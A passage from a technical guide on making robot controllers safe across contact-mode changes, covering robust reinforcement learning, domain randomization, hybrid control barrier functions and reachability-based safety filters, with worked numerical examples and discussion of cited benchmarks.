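Although the plans were safe in the smoothed model, some of the violations were collisions between the arms, and in others the bucket fell off the table. The planner with the error bound also had a slightly lower total cost, so here the extra safety did not reduce performance. But the comparison excludes every pair of start and target for which either planner found no feasible plan.

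As in the force-limit study, a smaller k was not always better. The tube shrank in proportion to k, but below a certain value the planner could no longer find a good sequence of contacts and ended further from its target.

The bound covers smoothing of the contact force but not of an object's shape. This mattered when the arms moved a box, because the direction of contact changes abruptly at its corners. The motion stayed inside the tube when the corners were not smoothed, but the box ended further from the target than it began. With smoothed corners, the box finished within 9 mm of the target, but the motion left the tube, so the guarantee no longer held.

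In a test on two real arms, the bucket stayed mostly within its tube, apart from noise in its measured position. The theorem assumes that mass, friction and shape are known exactly and that motion is slow enough to ignore momentum, so it doesn't cover a foot hitting the ground or a tray with less friction than expected.

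## Decide whether worst-case training can cover every mode

A designer can vary the conditions during training so that the controller learns to handle them, instead of adding a margin to a finished controller. This approach needs no Lipschitz constant, because a simulator that models both sticking and sliding can run on either side of a mode boundary. But training produces a single rule for choosing commands. If two modes need opposite commands in the same state, and the controller's inputs don't distinguish the modes, no single command will suit both, however long the training. The designer can check for this conflict before training.

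### The best policy against the worst model

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. The controller's policy is a rule that picks a command u in each state. The system then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and u, and the controller earns a reward. The value V of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ as before.

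A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set of models P. The goal is the policy that does best against the worst of them:

max over policies of min over P of expected total reward.

The calculation goes one step at a time:

V(state) = max over u of [reward + γ × min over P of expected V(next state)].

This resembles worst-case reachability, with total reward in place of the smallest distance from failure. It works only if the imaginary opponent may choose P separately for every state and command, an assumption called rectangularity. Kim and Sreenath explain in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) that a policy without memory can then do as well as one that uses the whole history. Rectangularity makes the problem solvable, but it means the controller can't use what it learns about friction at one step to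 predict friction at the next.

The designer must also choose the set of models available to the opponent. Kim and Sreenath use every model within a distance ε of a nominal one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p / nominal p) over all possible next states. This choice has a large effect at a mode boundary. Suppose the nominal model gives a box a 1% chance of slipping. With ε = 0.1, the opponent can raise that chance to about 8%. It can make the slip certain only if ε is at least log 100, or about 4.6.

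If the nominal model gives a slip zero probability, any model in which the box slips has infinite divergence from it, so no finite ε includes that model. For example, a simulator with static friction fixed at 0.5 never lets the box slip at 3.92 m/s². Increasing ε around that simulator doesn't add the slip, so the designer has to vary the friction itself.

### Adversarial training and domain randomization

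The exact calculation is too slow for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, so engineers approximate it. In adversarial training, a second neural network plays the opponent. The controller trains for a while against the current opponent, then the opponent trains to lower the controller's reward, and the two keep alternating. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, includes a version called RARL, whose opponent pushes on the feet of simulated legged robots with a force setting of 5 N.

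Such an opponent can trigger mode changes only through its pushes. In the earlier walking example, an extra 5 N of backward push raises the friction coefficient that the standing foot needs from 0.45 to 0.47. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.60, the foot still sticks, so the controller never experiences a slip in training. An opponent that could also lower the friction would have a better chance of causing one, but it might still not find the coefficient at which the foot slips. Lower friction hardly affects the reward until then, so the reward gives the opponent little guidance towards that value.

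In domain randomization, the simulator draws friction, mass and other parameters at random from fixed ranges at the start of each episode, or training run, rather than letting an opponent choose them. The parameters stay the same until the episode ends. The learning algorithm maximises the average reward over episodes. This is simple and fast, but a controller with a good average reward can still perform badly in the worst case.

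The box on the tray illustrates the difference. Suppose the coefficient of static friction is 0.42 on 99% of trays and 0.37 on the dusty 1%, the coefficient of sliding friction is 0.25, and there are 10 cm of bare tray behind the box. The training loss is the trip time, plus 5 s if the box is dropped.

| Acceleration | Trip time | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.12 m/s², the slip limit on clean trays | 0.99 s | 1.04 s | 5.99 s |
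| 3.63 m/s², the slip limit on dusty trays | 1.05 s | 1.05 s | 1.05 s |

Domain randomization favours the faster motion, which drops the box on every dusty tray, while worst-case training favours the slower one. Randomized training would also favour the slower motion if the penalty for a drop were raised above about 6.4 s, so its result depends on a number that the designer may have picked without thinking about dusty trays.

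### Why robust policies are often too cautious

The performance lost to worst-case training depends first on the size of the set. If the designer also allows for an oily tray with a friction coefficient of 0.05, the acceleration has to stay below 0.49 m/s², and every trip takes 2.9 s, even if no tray ever gets oily.

Rectangularity also makes the controller more cautious, because it lets the opponent combine worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a cart accelerates at a commanded 2 m/s² for 1 s and then brakes at 2 m/s² until it stops. Its motor delivers between 80% and 120% of the command. If that percentage stays constant, the longest trip is 2.4 m, at 120%. The opponent in a rectangular problem can choose 120% while the cart accelerates and 80% while it brakes, which lengthens the trip to 3.0 m. The controller therefore keeps an extra 60 cm clear, which is necessary only if the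 motor can weaken partway through the trip, for example because it overheats.

A policy that doesn't know which condition it faces must also compromise. On the tray, the penalty is small because driving for the dusty case adds only 0.06 s when the tray is clean. The penalty becomes large when the modes call for different actions and not just different speeds.

### Test for a common safe command

Suppose a robot pushes or pulls a box at the middle of one side, and x is the box's angle, which must stay between −1 and 1. The box drifts by 0.3 per step. If its left corner sticks to the floor, a push turns it one way, and if its right corner sticks, the same push turns it the other way. With b for the effect of the push u,

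next x = x + 0.3 + b u.

At x = 0.9, the safe commands are:

| b | Next x | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 + u | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| −1 | 1.2 − u | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| 0 | 1.2 | None |

Each mode is easy to handle once the robot knows which one it is in, but no command is safe in both. The general test has four steps:

1. List the modes, and the range of parameters within each.
2. For a given state, find the commands that keep the next state safe in each mode, within the motors' limits.
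3. Check whether any command appears in every list.
4. If one does, repeat the test at the states it leads to.

With several motors and linear conditions, step 3 is a linear program. The solver finds the command with the largest margin on its tightest condition. If that margin is negative, no common command exists.

The last step is easy to forget. In the example, a command is safe for both b = 1 and b = −1 only if

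|x + 0.3| + |u| ≤ 1.

The best choice is therefore u = 0, which keeps the box within its limit on the next step if x is at most 0.7. Starting from x = 0, this is safe for three steps, but x is then 0.9, and no choice of u guarantees that the next step is safe. If b can change at every step, the opponent can always choose the sign that makes b u positive or zero. Then x rises by at least 0.3 per step whatever the policy does, and the box eventually exceeds its limit from any starting angle.

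Enlarging the uncertainty set can't help, because each added value of b adds a condition, which can only remove commands from the list. Replacing the two modes with the whole interval from −1 to 1 makes matters worse, since the interval contains b = 0, where pushing has no effect. If the largest command is 1, the robot can't cancel the drift unless b is at least 0.3 in size. It would be better to describe the modes as two narrow intervals, such as −1.2 to −0.8 and 0.8 to 1.2.

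Domain randomization can hide this problem. If b = 1 in 90% of episodes, the best single command at x = 0.9 succeeds in those episodes and fails in the rest. The failures can look like insufficient training, but no network that sees only x could do better from that state.

### How large bounds make a robust filter infeasible

The same conflict can arise in a safety filter. Nguyen and Sreenath (2020), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics*, describe a filter that uses B = 1/h, which grows as the system approaches the edge of the safe set. The filter limits the growth rate of B to c × h, where c is a positive constant. If the nominal model predicts a growth rate μ, the true rate is

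μ + e + d μ.

The error e doesn't depend on μ, and its size is at most E. The error d scales with μ, and its size is at most D. Covering the worst case takes two conditions:

(1 + D) μ ≤ c h − E and (1 − D) μ ≤ c h − E.

Far from the edge, c h is larger than E and the filter can leave the command alone. Close to the edge, the right-hand side becomes negative. With c h − E = −1, the filter needs:

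| D | Growth rate the filter must request |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 or less |
| 0.5 | −2 or less |
| 0.9 | −10 or less |
| 0.99 | −100 or less |
| 1 or more | No rate works |

As D approaches 1, the filter requires a stronger and stronger correction, and a real motor reaches its limit well before D = 1. When D is above 1, the first condition requires a negative μ and the second requires a positive one, as in the box example. An error of d = −1 means the correction has no effect, like b = 0, and d = −2 means it has the opposite effect, like b = −1.

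Nguyen and Sreenath warn that bounds that are too large could make their optimization infeasible, while bounds that are too small could let the system violate its limits. They assume that a feasible command exists when the filter must also satisfy other constraints, and they leave a formal method for choosing the bounds to future work. Even a feasible filter can be so conservative that the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal.

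The method did very well with moderate uncertainty. Nguyen and Sreenath simulated a 32 kg two-legged robot carrying a load that the controller's model didn't include. To prevent slipping, they limited the ratio of horizontal to vertical force on the standing foot to 0.8, the assumed friction coefficient. With a 5 kg load, a controller that enforced this limit using the nominal model let the ratio reach about 1.1, while the robust version kept it near 0.3. With 15 kg, almost half the robot's weight, the robust version kept the ratio near 0.4, but the two non-robust controllers failed on the first step.

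In 100 simulations of ten steps each, with random loads of 5 to 15 kg and random footholds 0.35 to 0.55 m apart, the robust controller succeeded in 97% of runs and the non-robust one in 2%. An unknown load changes how strongly the robot responds to its motors but doesn't reverse the response, so one command can be safe for every load. The friction limit kept the standing foot in the sticking mode, so the simulations tested how well the filter avoids a slip, not how it would recover from one.

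A hardware experiment also tested the method on a cart on a spring, which had to stay below 1 cm although the controller's target was 2 cm. The robust filter held the limit in all five altered cases, which involved adding mass, attaching a second cart or shaking the table. The ordinary filter failed in all five.

### What memory can and can't do

If b is unknown but constant, the robot can find it by experiment. At x = 0, a small push of u = 0.2 takes the box to 0.5 if b = 1 and to 0.1 if b = −1. Both positions are safe, and the result shows which way to push. At x = 0.9 it is too late to test, because any push would fail in one of the modes.

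Measurement noise makes the deadline earlier. The two possible results differ by 2|u|, so if each measurement of the angle can be wrong by up to 0.05, the push has to be larger than 0.05 to tell them apart. The condition |x + 0.3| + |u| ≤ 1 then requires x to be below 0.65. On a real machine, the designer can do the same calculation with times, comparing how long the controller needs to recognise the mode with how long it has before no common safe command is left.

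Domain randomization suits a policy with memory, because the parameters stay fixed throughout each episode and a policy that works them out early earns more reward. Chen and colleagues' library contains such a policy, ATLA-SA, which trains against an opponent that distorts the controller's measurements. Its recurrent network uses the last 100 steps, or 0.8 s on the simulated hopper, to recognise a persistent distortion. In the tray example, the slipping box uses up 10 cm in 0.37 s, so the policy would have to react using much less than its full history.

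A policy trained this way may still do badly if friction changes during a run, because no training episode contained such a change. The designer can add sudden changes to the simulator, or use a separate program that estimates the mode while the robot runs and can switch controllers.

### Robust adversarial policy optimization

Kim and Sreenath try to get closer to the true worst case without training against extremes alone. Their method, robust adversarial policy optimization or RAPO, has two parts. One changes how often the controller trains in each of several simulators with different physical parameters. If h is now the average value that the policy expects in a simulator, that simulator's weight is

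weight ∝ starting weight × exp(−β h),

where β sets how strongly the method favours the difficult ones. Take three simulators with equal starting weights and expected values of 10, 10 and 5. With β = 0.2, the difficult one gets 58% of the weight and the others 21% each. A bound on the divergence from the starting weights determines β, so the method never trains on the worst simulator alone.

The other part makes the policy pessimistic about each step. Searching over every model within ε of the nominal one would take far too long, but the search reduces to a single number η:

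worst expected V = max over η of [−(1/η) log(average of exp(−η V)) − ε/η].

Suppose the value is 10 if a box sticks and 0 if it slips, and the nominal chance of a slip is 1%. The average is 9.9 and the worst possible value is 0. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 9.2. A neural network learns to predict η for each state and command, which avoids solving for η every time.

Neither part can add a mode that is missing from the simulators. A simulator whose weight starts at zero stays at zero, and the average never includes a next state that no simulator produces.

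Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated two-legged walker. They varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times their nominal values. Training covered only 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal and was repeated five times. RAPO's reward was close to that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, within the training range, and declined much less than PPO's outside it. Removing either part of the method made it less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline.

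The friction results suggest that this test crossed a mode boundary, although the paper doesn't record when the feet slipped. The curves are flat at and above the nominal coefficient because, as Kim and Sreenath explain, the friction force was the same. Coulomb's limit predicts this for feet that stick, since they don't use the extra friction capacity. The feet may have slipped at lower coefficients, but confirming this would require measuring their speed.

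A second test used a simulated quadrotor (a four-propeller drone) carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load was at most 0.25 kg and the cable at most 0.5 m long. The harder test doubled both limits and the range of random forces.

| Method | Tracking error, training range | Tracking error, harder test | Crashes, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
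| EPOpt, which trains on the worst-scoring simulators | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0 |

RAPO greatly improved robustness with almost no loss of nominal performance. Plain domain randomization also did well, cutting crashes by more than two thirds. But the crash rates should be read with some caution. The paper reports 20 episodes, and 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so either the table pools more runs or it contains an error. If there were only 20 runs, a true crash rate of 14% would still produce no crashes about 5% of the time.

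A slack cable stops pulling on the load, which changes the dynamics abruptly, much as losing contact does. Kim and Sreenath mention such hybrid effects as a difficulty of the task, but they don't report whether the cable went slack in these runs.

### What the RobustRLlib benchmark tested

The RAPO experiments compared it with four other methods on two systems. Chen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 273 altered conditions. Their main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms and 220 of the conditions, in simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. Most of the algorithms trained on the unaltered task, while the randomized and adversarial ones trained on their own variations of it. Each algorithm had five training runs, with 20 test episodes per condition.

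On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a strong reference policy, the robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest alterations. Under the strongest, the lead shrank to 5.1 points, and both groups scored lower. Part of the lead comes from better underlying algorithms. Chen and colleagues compared methods that alter the simulator, such as RARL and domain randomization, with the same algorithms without those alterations. The gain was 6.6 points, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 9.6.

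These averages are weak evidence about mode boundaries. Only 18 of the 220 conditions change friction: eight in a maze, six in a car race and four on a door latch. The three walking and running tasks change gravity, body shape and motor strength, but not friction. In those tasks, domain randomization covered changes of up to 10%, while the tests went up to 40%. The lead may therefore have shrunk partly because the training ranges were too narrow.

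In the maze, the most suggestive case, domain randomization covered dry friction of up to 7.5 N on the moving particle, while the tests used 10 to 40 N. A particle can stick if friction exceeds the force its motors supply, which would be a change of mode, but the benchmark records only scores, not contact modes.

In separate tests on a simulated hopper, domain randomization with the SAC algorithm did best when the dynamics changed, and ATLA-SA did best when the measurements or commands were wrong. Chen and colleagues then combined changes in friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, noise and delay. ATLA-SA and the best algorithm trained on recorded data both fell below half their nominal scores. Friction ranged from 0.38 to 1.06 times nominal, so some runs may have involved slipping, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other changes.

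The benchmark's humanoid tests come closer to a change of mode. The randomized controllers for a simulated Unitree G1 trained on friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.1, and one test used 0.1. At 0.1, a foot carrying 300 N can push sideways with only 30 N before it slips. A normal walking gait probably needs more, so the feet very likely went from gripping to slipping in this test, although again the paper doesn't report when they slipped.

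In another task, a robot arm opened a drawer under conditions outside its training range. The tests changed the friction of the robot and the handle, but always set the static and sliding coefficients equal. In training, the handle's sliding coefficient was never below its static one. A real fingertip often loses grip suddenly when it starts to slip, as the box on the tray does. Neither the training nor the test settings represent that loss on the handle.

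In a drawer-opening task, domain randomization did not protect a joint-limit constraint that was missing from the training objective. PPO with domain randomization opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the allowed strain on the joint limits in every episode. SPiDR, which adds a safety constraint to randomized training, opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the allowance in 84% of episodes.

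SPiDR also penalises situations in which simulators with different parameters predict different next states. Unlike the spread between networks trained on the same data, this disagreement can reveal a mode boundary, because an object may slip in some simulators and stick in others. The disagreement can be small at first, because an object that has just started to slip hardly moves in one time step.

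### Randomized training across friction and terrain

Despite these gaps, there is a strong practical case for randomized training. Walking robots make and break contact at every step, and reinforcement learning has produced controllers that walk on real hardware, such as the one Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained for the Go1. Huang and colleagues' tray-carrying humanoid also performed well under random friction and mass in simulation. The friction range in the G1 tests comes from an earlier project that moved humanoid controllers from simulation to real robots. None of these controllers needed a list of contact modes.

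Randomization can work here because the training range often includes both sides of the boundary between modes, and some commands work well in both. Suppose a gait needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.45. If coefficients are drawn evenly from 0.2 to 1.1, the foot slips in about 28% of training episodes, which gives the policy plenty of training data on slipping. Shorter, more upright steps are safe on both dry and slippery floors.

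The policy gets much less practice with a boundary near the end of the range. If the foot slips only below 0.22, about 2% of episodes include a slip, and a policy that falls in every one of them loses only 2% of its average score. The designer can correct this by finding the boundary first and drawing, say, half the episodes from each side of it. The designer should then report a separate test failure rate for each side, because a single average would hide failures in the 2% of episodes that include a slip.

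## Prove safety across mode switches

Training on both sides of a mode boundary gives a controller practice in each mode, but it doesn't prove that the controller is safe in either. The usual CBF proof doesn't cover a switch, because it limits how fast h can fall over time, and an impact can change h in no time at all. A proof for a hybrid system needs two conditions:

- Within each mode, some permitted command keeps h from falling faster than the CBF condition allows.
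- At each switch, h is at least 0 in every state that the switch could produce.

*Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2020) calls a function that meets such conditions a hybrid control barrier function. If h starts at 0 or above, the condition within the mode keeps it there until the next switch. The switch condition keeps h at or above 0 as the next mode begins, and the same argument applies to that mode. Unlike a calculation with the saltation matrix, this proof covers large errors and doesn't assume a fixed order of modes.

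### A ball on a paddle

A paddle bounces a ball whose peak height must stay between 0.5 m and 1 m. If the ball is at height x with velocity v, its peak height is

p = x + v²/(2g).

Gravity changes v at a rate of −g, so p changes at a rate of v − v = 0. The peak height therefore stays constant during flight, which satisfies the condition within the mode.

At a bounce, the ball keeps a fraction e of its speed relative to the paddle. If it lands at speed s while the paddle moves up at speed w, it leaves at

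e s + (1 + e) w.

A peak between 0.5 m and 1 m requires this speed to be between 3.13 and 4.43 m/s. A higher e always gives a faster rebound, so the designer has to check the upper limit with the highest e and the lower limit with the lowest e. The same paddle speed must satisfy both:

| Peak before the bounce | Safe paddle speed, e from 0.7 to 0.8 | Safe paddle speed, e from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
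| 1 m | 0.02 to 0.49 m/s | None |
| 0.75 m | 0.26 to 0.76 m/s | None |
| 0.5 m | 0.55 to 1.07 m/s | None |

With the narrower range of e, a safe paddle speed exists after every permitted peak. With the wider range, any paddle speed that lifts the ball high enough when e = 0.5 throws it too high when e = 0.9. Measuring the ball's flight perfectly wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in the bounce.

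Lindemann and colleagues assume each jump has a single known outcome. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) allows a set of outcomes and requires the condition to hold for the worst of them, as in the table. It also uses several barrier functions at once, which suits a task with both an upper and a lower limit. In its example, a pendulum that hits a wall has to keep its energy between two values, and the controller chooses the restitution.

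Such a proof may also cover less time than a reader expects. If a ball falls from 1 m onto a still floor with e = 0.8, the standard model gives infinitely many bounces in the first 4.1 s. A proof can cover all of them without covering anything after 4.1 s. The paddle avoids this problem because the ball must rise at least 0.5 m between bounces, which takes at least 0.64 s.

### Impulses and waiting times

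The controller can also cause a jump. A short thruster burn changes a spacecraft's velocity almost at once, so the switch condition applies, with the impulse size as the command. If the thruster then has to cool down, the impulse must also leave the spacecraft in a state from which it will stay safe until the thruster can fire again.

Suppose a spacecraft is 100 m from an obstacle and closing at 0.4 m/s, and each impulse is followed by a wait of 300 s. Ignoring gravity, a suitable function is

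h = distance − closing speed × remaining wait.

Between impulses, the distance and the remaining wait fall together, so h stays constant. If the spacecraft fires now and its closing speed doesn't change, h is 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −20 m, so the impulse must slow the approach to 0.33 m/s or less. A condition on distance alone would accept the unsafe impulse, because the spacecraft is still 100 m away when it fires.

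### Learning h from data

For most machines, nobody can write down a suitable h, so Lindemann and colleagues train a neural network to represent it. They assume that the equations for each mode and jump are known, and that an expert controller has supplied examples of safe states and commands. Training requires h to be positive at the safe states and negative in a ring around them. Each of the two safety conditions must also hold with a margin m at its own set of samples.

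A Lipschitz argument then extends the conditions to the states between samples. If every state is within a distance r of a sample, and the quantity in the condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

value at any state ≥ value at the nearest sample − L r ≥ m − L r.

This is at least 0 if r ≤ m/L. The argument still works for a system that jumps, because the method checks states in flight and states at impact separately. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant across the mode boundary, but the jump rule must be Lipschitz.

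They tested the method on a simulated ball with a speed limit of 2 m/s, giving the controller artificial control over the ball's acceleration and restitution. The ball started at 1.9 m/s downwards, and the nominal controller used a restitution of 1.2, so the ball would have exceeded the limit. The learned function kept the ball's speed within the limit and was slightly more conservative than the exact solution.

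This is good evidence for the learned function but not a complete proof. Both safety conditions held at all the samples, but the spacing requirement for extending them beyond the samples held at only 98.74% of the samples, and the theorem requires 100%. The check also estimated L from the slope at each sample, which can miss a steeper slope nearby.

The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. At the ball's sample spacing of 0.02, a unit square needs about 2,500 points and a four-dimensional unit cube about 6 million. Lindemann and colleagues' other test used a simulated two-legged walker with four state variables. They started one leg in the same state every time they collected data, so that they could plot the results clearly. The learned filter kept the walker going for at least eight steps from many of the tested starts, including some where the expert controller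 failed, but they do not report checking the full theorem.

### Reachability with jumps and switches

Worst-case reachability needs no samples from an expert. It computes the safe set directly, as the states whose value V against the imaginary opponent is positive. Choi, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability*, extended this calculation to jumps by adding one rule for states on the switching surface:

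V(state before the jump) = V(state after the jump).

A robot whose foot is about to hit the ground is therefore exactly as safe as it will be just after impact. Choi and colleagues used this rule to find the states from which walking robots can return to a regular gait. The resulting controller can use a jump in the state that reduces an error. Lyapunov methods can do the same analysis much faster, but Choi and colleagues explain that these methods often find only a small fraction of those states.

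Borquez, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions*, added multiple modes with two kinds of switch. The physics forces some switches, such as a robot leaving the ground when its leg is fully extended. The controller chooses others, such as changing from walking to crawling. With l(x) again the distance from failure, the calculation in discrete steps is:

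- if the state may stay in its mode, V = the smaller of l(x) and the best value among staying and switching;
- if the physics forces a switch, V = the best value after any switch available there.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) use these values to build a safety filter. When the nominal controller proposes a switch, the filter looks up V for the state and mode that would follow. If V is negative, the filter substitutes the safest available switch. It then passes the motor command through unchanged unless the state is on the edge of the safe set. They prove that the system stays in the safe set under any nominal controller, including a learned one.

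The calculation stores V on a grid. Its running time grows in proportion to the time span, with the square of the number of modes, and exponentially with the number of state variables. For a four-legged robot with four state variables, the grid had 980,000 points per mode and the calculation took about seven hours. Adding two variables with 70 grid points each would multiply the running time by 4,900, to almost four years. Looking up a value in the finished table takes about a millisecond.

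### A jumping robot, a spacecraft and a robot dog

Borquez and colleagues first tested the filter in simulation on a 1 kg jumping robot with a 0.5 m leg. The robot can push against the ground but has no control in the air, so it has to be on a safe path when it takes off. One nominal controller moved it straight along the ground, and another made low hops. Both would have hit obstacles taller than the leg, and the filter added higher jumps that cleared them. The filter acted earlier at the second obstacle because the robot was still coming down from its first jump.

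The simulated spacecraft can fire its thrusters for 60 s and must then wait 300 s before firing them again. It would have hit obstacles near another satellite if left to drift, but the filter started the thrusters in time from both starting positions shown.

The 2026 paper also extends the calculation to tasks in which the system must reach a goal and avoid failure. The planner then accepts a state only if some sequence of commands and switches takes the system to the goal in time without failing on the way, even under the worst permitted disturbance.

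The main test of this planner used a Unitree Go1 on a course with poles, a slope, a low overhang and slippery gravel. The planner chose the robot's speed, direction and gait, and a separate controller moved the legs. In simulation, Borquez and colleagues compared it with two versions of model predictive control, which planned 2.5 s ahead, and with MPPI, which chooses commands from random trial runs and planned 0.4 s ahead. Each method made 100 attempts at each level of disturbance. Among attempts that reached the goal, these shares were free of collisions:

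| Disturbance | Reachability planner | Model predictive control | The same with a CBF | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| 0.2 m/s | 99% | 84% | 90% | 17% |
| 0.4 m/s | 81% | 48% | 44% | 15% |

The extra safety added almost no time. Without disturbances, the planner averaged 22.9 s, against 22.7 s for plain model predictive control, and at 0.4 m/s it was about 2 s faster. The CBF version added little protection at 0.4 m/s because it could violate the CBF condition at a penalty, which kept the problem feasible but removed the guarantee.

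The planner itself had collisions at 0.4 m/s, even though its calculation allowed for disturbances of up to 0.5 m/s. Borquez and colleagues attribute them to errors in following the planned motion, which could push the total disturbance past 0.5 m/s. The robot's deepest overlap with an obstacle averaged 4.8 cm, less than the grid spacing of 10 cm. A designer should therefore enlarge the obstacles to cover the grid's error as well as the disturbance.

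On the real robot, they report 10 trials with a conventional leg controller and a learned one, including kicks and pulls. The robot reached the goal without a collision in all of them. In one trial, someone pulled it back towards the overhang, and the planner switched it to crawling again. Ten trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a robot that failed 26% of the time would still complete ten in a row about 5% of the time.

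The modes in this experiment are gaits. The planner's model has no separate equations for a foot that sticks, slips or loses contact, and includes these effects in the 0.5 m/s disturbance. The test therefore shows that the method can plan gait changes on a real robot, but it doesn't prove safety across changes of contact mode.

### Use the contact force in the proof

A grid or a separate function for every mode becomes impractical for a robot with many contacts. Ten contacts that can each be open or closed give 1,024 modes. A linear complementarity system avoids listing the modes. It describes motion with linear equations that include the contact force, and the complementarity rule determines that force.

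To prove safety, the designer can look for a Lyapunov function, a positive quantity V that falls at every step. If V starts below some value c, it stays below c, so h = c − V defines a safe set. The useful addition is to let V depend on the contact force λ as well as the state. Take the one-state example

next x = −1.5x + λ,

where λ = x when x is positive (contact) and λ = 0 otherwise. Without contact, each step reverses x and makes it 1.5 times as large. With contact, it reverses x and halves it. The system is stable because the two alternate, but x² is not a valid Lyapunov function, since it grows during the step without contact. Instead, use

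V = x² − (2/3)λ².

| x | V | Next x | Next V |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

V now falls by a quarter at every step. If the system starts at x = −1, V never exceeds 1, so x stays between −1 and 1.73. One formula covers both modes because the contact force changes V automatically when contact begins.

For a real machine, an optimizer searches for the coefficients of V, using the complementarity rule to exclude impossible combinations of state and force. With 4 state variables and 10 contact forces, a quadratic V has only 105 coefficients. Choi and colleagues note that such searches are typically easy to pose when the controller is fixed, but are not guaranteed to find the best solution when the controller is also unknown. A state reset generally causes the same difficulty.

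The designer must still know how strongly contact affects the motion. If the contact term in the example were 10% weaker, x would shrink to 0.6 of its size instead of half, and this V would no longer fall at every step. Changing 2/3 to 0.6 would repair the proof. If the term were 20% weaker, the system would be unstable and no Lyapunov function would exist.

### Filters for piecewise affine models

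A piecewise affine model divides the states and commands into regions and uses a linear equation plus a constant in each. A safety filter finds, for each region, the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed, and then picks the closest of these. When the safety conditions are linear, each search is quick.

Suppose a robot pushes a 1 kg box that is at rest on a table. Static friction is 5 N, sliding friction is 3 N, and the box's speed must not exceed 0.15 m/s after a 0.1 s step. The robot's controller proposes a push of 9 N:

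- In the sticking region, the push is at most 5 N and the box doesn't move. The closest safe push is 5 N.
- In the sliding region, the push is above 5 N and the box reaches 0.1 × (push − 3), which is more than 0.2 m/s. No push is safe.

The filter therefore outputs 5 N, which is on the mode boundary. If the true static friction is 4.9 N, the box slides and reaches 0.2 m/s, well over the limit. A filter that changes the command as little as possible tends to place it on the boundary whenever the next mode is unsafe, which removes the controller's margin. If static friction could be as low as 4.5 N, the designer should limit the sticking region to 4.5 N, which reduces the maximum push by 0.5 N.

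Planning several steps ahead is harder because each step can be in a different region. With 3 regions and 10 steps there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, although a solver can usually rule out most of them early. Many neural networks are piecewise affine, so the same kind of filter can use a learned model. However, such a model still smooths over the jump at a mode boundary.

### When the switching surface is wrong

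All these proofs depend on a description of the modes and of where the switches happen. Borquez and colleagues leave learned switching surfaces to future work, and their planner needs a map of the course in advance. The 2026 paper does explain how to handle an uncertain outcome at a known surface, by letting the opponent pick the forced switch instead of the controller. The same idea can cover an uncertain surface. If the surface lies somewhere within a band, the opponent decides at each state in the band whether the switch has happened, so

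V = the smaller of the value without a switch and the value after it.

A barrier function must satisfy both conditions throughout the band. Jirwankar and colleagues' framework allows this because the states where the system may move continuously can overlap with those where it may jump, and their theorem covers every resulting motion.

For example, suppose a robot's foot must touch the floor at no more than 0.5 m/s and can slow its descent at up to 5 m/s². When descending faster than that, at v m/s, it must be at least (v² − 0.25)/10 metres above the floor to slow down in time. If the floor could be up to 10 mm higher or lower than mapped, the foot must already have slowed to 0.5 m/s when it is 10 mm above the mapped level.

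| Downward speed | Height needed, floor known | Height needed, floor ±10 mm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 11 mm | 21 mm | 91% |
| 0.8 m/s | 39 mm | 49 mm | 26% |
| 1.0 m/s | 75 mm | 85 mm | 13% |

Over all speeds from 0.5 to 1 m/s, the unsafe region above the mapped floor becomes 30% larger. This reduces performance only slightly. A foot coming down at 1 m/s lands 10 ms later if the floor is where the map puts it.

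The same uncertainty can rule out a much larger share of the safe states when there are few of them. Suppose a robot's foot has to land on a stepping stone, and the foot's centre can safely be anywhere in a strip 30 mm wide. If each edge of the strip could be 10 mm further in than mapped, only the middle 10 mm is provably safe. If each edge could be 15 mm further in, no foothold is provably safe, and the robot needs a better map or another route.

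Widening a band doesn't help if the model is missing a mode. The simulated jumping robot has modes for standing and flying but none for slipping. One of its nominal controllers pushes sideways with 5 N while supporting a weight of 9.8 N, which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.51. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.4, a real foot would slip, and the proof would no longer describe the robot's motion. The designer can add a slipping mode or limit the sideways force so that the foot sticks at the lowest expected friction.

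A bounded disturbance can also represent unlisted modes if their effects are small enough. In the Go1 tests, Borquez and colleagues laid slippery plastic film that was not in the planner's map, and the robot still avoided the obstacles. The guarantee covers such a surface only while slipping and all other errors together change the robot's velocity by no more than 0.5 m/s. It doesn't cover a fall, because the planner's model has no state for a fallen robot.

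## Identify the change while running, or hand over to a recovery controller
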